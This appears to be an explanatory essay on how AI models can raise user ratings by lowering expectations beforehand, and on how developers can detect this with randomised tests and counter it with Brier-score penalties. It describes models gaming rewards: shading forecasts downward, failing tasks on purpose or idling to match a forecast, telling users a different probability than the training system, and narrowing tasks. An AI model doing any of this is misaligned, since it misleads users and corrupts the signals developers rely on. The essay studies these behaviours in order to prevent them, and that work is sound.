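A company can't tell from star ratings alone whether users are satisfied because the work was good or because they expected little. The easiest remedy is to ask users, before the work arrives, how good they expect it to be on the same scale, and to store the answer beside the rating. Morabito and colleagues propose a short questionnaire of this kind because the systems that collect users' judgments today don't measure expectations.

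They also propose hiding the model's identity, so that its reputation can't affect the rating as the web pages did in their experiment. But users may still recognise a model from its answers. Hiding the name also doesn't stop the assistant from lowering expectations itself, for example by telling Dana that it isn't much of a writer.

Asking users twice what they expect can show whether the assistant lowered their expectations. The first answer, recorded before the conversation, reflects advertising, reputation and past use. The second, recorded after the assistant gives its forecast but before the user sees the work, also reflects the effect of that forecast.

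The company can then report ratings with expectation as a covariate, a variable the analysis holds constant. Suppose version A of an assistant averages 4.2 stars from users who expected 3.0, and version B averages 4.0 from users who expected 4.0. If an experiment has found that each extra star of expectation lowers the rating by 0.3 when the work stays the same, then at a common expectation of 3.5, A would get 4.05 and B would get 4.15, so B is better although A has the higher raw rating.

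The 0.3 estimate has to come from an experiment, because in surveys, higher expectations usually go with higher ratings. With a survey estimate of plus 0.3, the same adjustment would move A up to 4.35 and B down to 3.85 and increase the error.

Asking users what they expect can also change the ratings they give later. Ofir and Simonson, in *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience*, found that customers who stated their expectations before a purchase could end up judging the shopping experience and the firm more harshly. A company should therefore ask only a random sample of its users about their expectations and check whether their ratings differ from those of the users it didn't ask.

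### Why subtracting the expectation misleads

The management researcher Jeffrey Edwards has argued for years against subtracting expectation scores (E) from performance scores (P). P − E is zero both for someone who expected a 2 and got a 2 and for someone who expected a 9 and got a 9. *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) points out that the subtraction also assumes a point of expectation lowers satisfaction by exactly as much as a point of performance raises it.

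Subtracting expectations (E) from perceived performance (P) can make expectations appear to affect satisfaction when they don't. Suppose satisfaction depends only on perceived performance, and expectations vary just as widely but are unrelated to perceived performance. P − E will still correlate with satisfaction at 0.71, because P accounts for half of its variance. Edwards describes this happening in research on new employees. Studies that subtracted expectations from experiences seemed to show that met expectations make people satisfied, while studies that entered the two as separate variables found that satisfaction depended on experience, whatever people had expected.

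Edwards argues that asking people directly whether a service was better than expected doesn't solve the problem, because it only leaves the subtraction to the respondent. People don't subtract consistently. Edwards reanalysed a survey that asked people how much they had of each of 13 job features, how much they wanted and how large the gap was. The reported gap behaved like a subtraction for only five of the 13. Sorting users into "fell short", "met" and "exceeded" loses more information. Cutting a normally distributed difference into three equal groups loses about as much statistical power as discarding 28 percent of the sample.

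Edwards's alternative is polynomial regression, which keeps both numbers and lets the data decide how they combine:

S = b0 + b1·P + b2·E + b3·P² + b4·P·E + b5·E²

Subtraction is the special case in which b2 equals −b1 and the last three coefficients are zero, so researchers can test it instead of assuming it. If only the experience matters, b1 is the only slope that differs from zero. If people dislike any mismatch, b3 and b5 are negative and equal, and b4 is positive and twice their size. Researchers often plot the fitted equation as a surface above a grid of P and E, a technique that The Change Lab's *Foundations of Response Surface Analysis for Congruence Hypothesis* (2025) traces to chemistry. The surface has no sharp corner, so it can only approximate loss aversion. Edwards gives a version with separate slopes for results above and below the expectation.

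The choice of method can change the conclusion. *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (Edwards, 1994) reports that dropping the assumptions built into subtraction nearly tripled the explained variance in job satisfaction. *Expectation confirmation* (Brown, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2008) applied the full equation to 648 bank employees who were moving to a new computer system. The employees stated their expectations after training and described their experience four to six months after the change. At the middle of the scale, each extra point of experienced ease of use went with 0.48 points more satisfaction, while each extra point of expected ease went with 0.08 points more, which could be chance. For usefulness the figures were 0.43 and −0.01. These results are clearly inconsistent with the equal and opposite slopes that subtraction requires.

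Those employees had months to learn what the system was like, so their old predictions may no longer have influenced them. The result is weak evidence about a rating that Omar gives ten minutes after hearing a forecast. Still, it is a reason not to assume from theory alone that expectations matter.

Other studies that used the method did find an influence. In the study where users of human resources software disliked any mismatch, the regression revealed a pattern that a straight-line model would have missed. *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal, 2014) compared six models on data from 1,113 people and found that Anderson's idea, assimilation for small gaps and contrast for large ones, fitted perceived usefulness best. *Using Expectation Disconfirmation Theory and Polynomial Modeling to Understand Trust in Technology* found that disconfirmation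 had a straight-line relationship with people's willingness to trust a technology after a short introduction, but a curved one after a long introduction. Analyzing an assistant's regular users may therefore require the full equation, even if a simpler one suits its new users.

Even a well-fitted regression can mislead a developer, because holding perceived performance (P) constant leaves out assimilation. With the weights used earlier (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5), the regression would give a slope of 0.9 for P and −0.4 for expectation (E), which suggests that lowering expectations always raises satisfaction. But when assimilation is strong (a = 0.6), lowering the expectation by one point also lowers P, so satisfaction falls by 0.14. Measuring the total effect requires changing the message while keeping the work the same.

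### A randomised check

Suppose a company wants to test whether its agent gets higher satisfaction ratings by giving a modest forecast before it enters receipts in a spreadsheet. The company prepares a set of 300 receipts and a finished spreadsheet with six known errors, then recruits 3,200 people. It randomly assigns the forecast each person sees, and gives everyone the same spreadsheet after the same wait.

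| Group (800 people each) | What the agent says before starting |
|---|---|
| No forecast | Nothing about its chances |
| Accurate | About 85 in 100 of these jobs need no major correction |
| Low | About 50 in 100 of these jobs need no major correction |
| Apology | It isn't very good at this kind of work |

After reading the message, half of each group states an expectation and the other half isn't asked for one. Everyone rates the spreadsheet when it arrives and again after seeing the list of errors. The company also records how many errors each person found without help, whether they would give the agent the next job, and whether they quit before seeing the result. Morabito and colleagues made participants answer three questions about the web page before they could start, and a similar test would catch people who hadn't read the message.

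If ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, as in the shopping experiment with human customers, 400 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 stars four times out of five. Doubling the groups lets the company compare the low and accurate groups using only people who never heard the expectation question.

| Expectation in the low group | Rating in the low group | Likely meaning |
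|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Contrast outweighs assimilation, so ratings reward underpromising |
| Lower | Lower | Assimilation outweighs contrast, so underpromising would not pay |
| Lower | Same | The two effects cancel, or expectations don't matter for this task |
| Same | Higher | The message changed what people felt they were owed, or whom they blamed |
| Same | Same | People didn't believe the message, so the test is uninformative |

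Comparing users who receive an accurate forecast with users who receive none measures the effect of honest information on satisfaction. In the emergency department, telling patients the median wait made no difference to their satisfaction. The company should also count the users who quit, because the average rating can rise when the most demanding users leave.

The experiment deceives the low group, so the company would have to tell them the truth afterwards. It could avoid the deception by showing people recorded conversations with and without the agent's own forecast, but they would have less at stake in someone else's job and might react less strongly.

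A company can use the same idea before it releases a new version. It pairs the old and new work with each of the old and new opening messages, which gives four groups. The ratings below are invented.

| | Old opening message | New opening message |
|---|---|---|
| **Old work** | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| **New work** | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The new version scores 0.3 stars higher than the old one, but 0.2 of that gain comes from its opening message. Without the two mixed groups, the company would credit the whole gain to better work.

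### Scoring the forecast

Even after a developer detects the problem, training will keep strengthening whatever raises the reward. The developer can counter this by adding a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, usually the Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability. If the agent states a probability f that it will succeed, the penalty is (1 − f)² when it succeeds and f² when it fails. An agent that states 0.7 loses 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure.

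Let q be the agent's true chance of success. The average penalty is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the penalty is smallest when f equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. If nothing else affected the reward, the agent would do best by stating its true chance.

Ratings do affect it, though. Suppose the rating adds b to the reward for each unit by which the forecast falls below the true chance, and the Brier score has weight w. Leaving out parts that don't depend on f, the average reward is:

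b(q − f) − w(f − q)²

Its slope with respect to f is −b − 2w(f − q), which is zero at:

f = q − b/(2w)

With q = 0.8, b = 0.2 and w = 1, the best forecast is 0.7, a shading of 0.1. The penalty reduces the shading but never eliminates it, because near the truth a small error adds almost nothing to the penalty, while lowering the forecast raises the rating at a constant rate. Doubling w halves the shading to 0.05. In the earlier example of users choosing between an assistant and a specialist, the average loss grew with the square of the gap, so halving the shading would cut the loss to a quarter.

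The formula also covers ratings given before the outcome, which reward optimism. In that case b is negative, and a reward of the same size leads the agent to report 0.9.

The randomised check can be used to estimate b. If the low forecast, which was 0.35 below the accurate one, raised the average rating by 0.28 stars, that is 0.07 of the four-star range from one to five, so b is 0.07/0.35, or 0.2. A developer could then remove the incentive by adding b·f to the reward, which exactly offsets the rating lost by forecasting higher, so the agent's best forecast would be q. In practice b will differ between users and tasks, and any error in the estimate biases the forecast. If the developer sets b at 0.3 when it is really 0.2, the agent overpromises by 0.05.

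A Brier score needs a probability and an outcome to compare it with, so it can't be applied to a statement like "I'm not much of a writer." A time estimate can be scored if the agent states the probability that it will finish within twenty minutes. The developer must also score the forecast that the user reads, because an agent could report an accurate probability to the training system and a lower one to the user.

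### An agent that fails on purpose

An agent can influence the outcome it forecasts. It can say that it has no chance of fixing a bug, leave the bug alone and receive a perfect Brier score of 0. An agent that tries, has an 80 percent chance of success and says so receives an average penalty of 0.16, so the score by itself favours not trying. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward permits it. An agent can game a time estimate in much the same way by forecasting forty minutes and idling until forty minutes have passed.

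The remedy is to reward success as well. If success earns v, the chance of success is q, and the forecast is honest, the average reward is vq − wq(1 − q). Failing on purpose with a forecast of zero earns nothing, so trying is always at least as good if v is no smaller than w. This matches Tan and colleagues' finding that a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus k times the Brier score, is safe only when k is at most 1. When w is larger than v, the agent does better by giving up on any task where q is below 1 − v/w.

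This limits how much a developer can raise the weight on the Brier score. The table assumes v = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Weight on the Brier score (w) | Forecast when the true chance is 0.8 | Gives up when its chance is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | Never |
| 1 | 0.70 | Never |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.8 |

To reduce shading below 0.1 without encouraging deliberate failure, a developer has to raise v and w together, which is the same as making the user's rating a smaller part of the reward.

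The forecast needs its own score, and the work must be judged separately, by tests or by people who have not seen the forecast. If the people who award v have read a modest forecast, a contrast effect can raise v just as it raised the rating, and the incentive to lower expectations returns. Success also has to be measured against the user's original request. Otherwise, an agent could collect both rewards by narrowing the task and forecasting certain success.

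Researchers have trained models with this kind of reward where answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. When the model states its confidence honestly, the average reward is q², where q is the chance of being right, so the reward always rises with that chance. They proved that the best policy is to give the most likely answer with an accurate confidence.

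They compared it with a model trained only on correctness, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
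| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy by less than a point. On unfamiliar tests, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a model that has learned to state its confidence accurately on trivia may not do so on cover letters. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward and draws on the confidence a model expresses both while reasoning and in its final prediction. Neither method included a user's rating, so neither tested whether the Brier score can counteract a rating's influence.

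Log loss, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also a proper scoring rule. But Damani and colleagues point out that it can reward wrong answers, because its penalty has no upper limit. If the chance of success is 10 percent, an honest answer gains an average of 0.1 for correctness and loses about 0.33 in log loss, so deliberately failing and forecasting failure scores higher, at 0. With the Brier score at equal weight, trying scores 0.01 on average, which is still better than deliberate failure.

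Some scoring rules penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, even though honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward. Tan and colleagues tested one that rewards a right answer with c, the stated confidence, and a wrong one with c + ln(1 − c). If the true chance of being right is 0.8, saying 0.9 loses about twice as much expected reward as saying 0.7. They found that models trained on rules that penalize one kind of error less tended to make that kind of error. A developer could therefore teach an agent to underpromise without using any ratings, by choosing a rule that penalizes underconfidence less.

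### What the other remedies cost

Developers can also leave the user's rating as it is and train on a second rater's judgment of the work, made after the agent's forecasts and apologies are deleted from the conversation. The user can't provide this second rating, because they have already read the apology. Deciding what to delete is difficult. "The limit might be 30 days, but I'm not sure" gives a user information about both the law and the assistant's uncertainty, and a rater who never sees the doubt can't give credit for it. Outside raters also don't know what the user needed.

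Automated judges are cheaper, but they can judge poorly even when they haven't been shown the forecast. In Morabito and colleagues' study, GPT-5's scores agreed moderately with human ratings of work done with Claude models (a correlation of 0.48). For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18, too low to distinguish from chance. The study leaves open whether a judge would change its scores if it were told which model it was judging.

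Hindsight ratings remove the reward for optimism but leave the forecast in place as the standard, so they don't replace any of this.

Dropping ratings from the reward would remove the incentive. This works best for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A cover letter can't be checked that way, and without ratings a developer would need another source of information about tone, clarity and usefulness. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training on correctness alone also left the model worse calibrated on other tests than before training. A developer could instead keep collecting ratings but use them only to spot problems. The ratings would keep most of their value as a measure, provided nobody tunes the model to raise them.

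Training an assistant to be honest about its ability addresses the problem most directly. The most developed tool for this is the Brier score, but it works only for tasks where the assistant states a probability and the outcome can be checked. Much of an assistant's modesty, such as apologies and excuses, involves neither. For these, a developer would have to compare the assistant's remarks with its record and penalise those the record doesn't support, which requires a judge that can interpret the remarks correctly.

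A simpler measure is to train the assistant not to predict its own success, so that it has no forecast to lower. The company could instead display a figure from its own logs, such as the share of recent cover letters that users kept without major changes. But one figure can't reflect how hard a particular request is. The company also profits from high ratings, so it would have a reason to understate the figure unless an outside auditor could check it against the logs.
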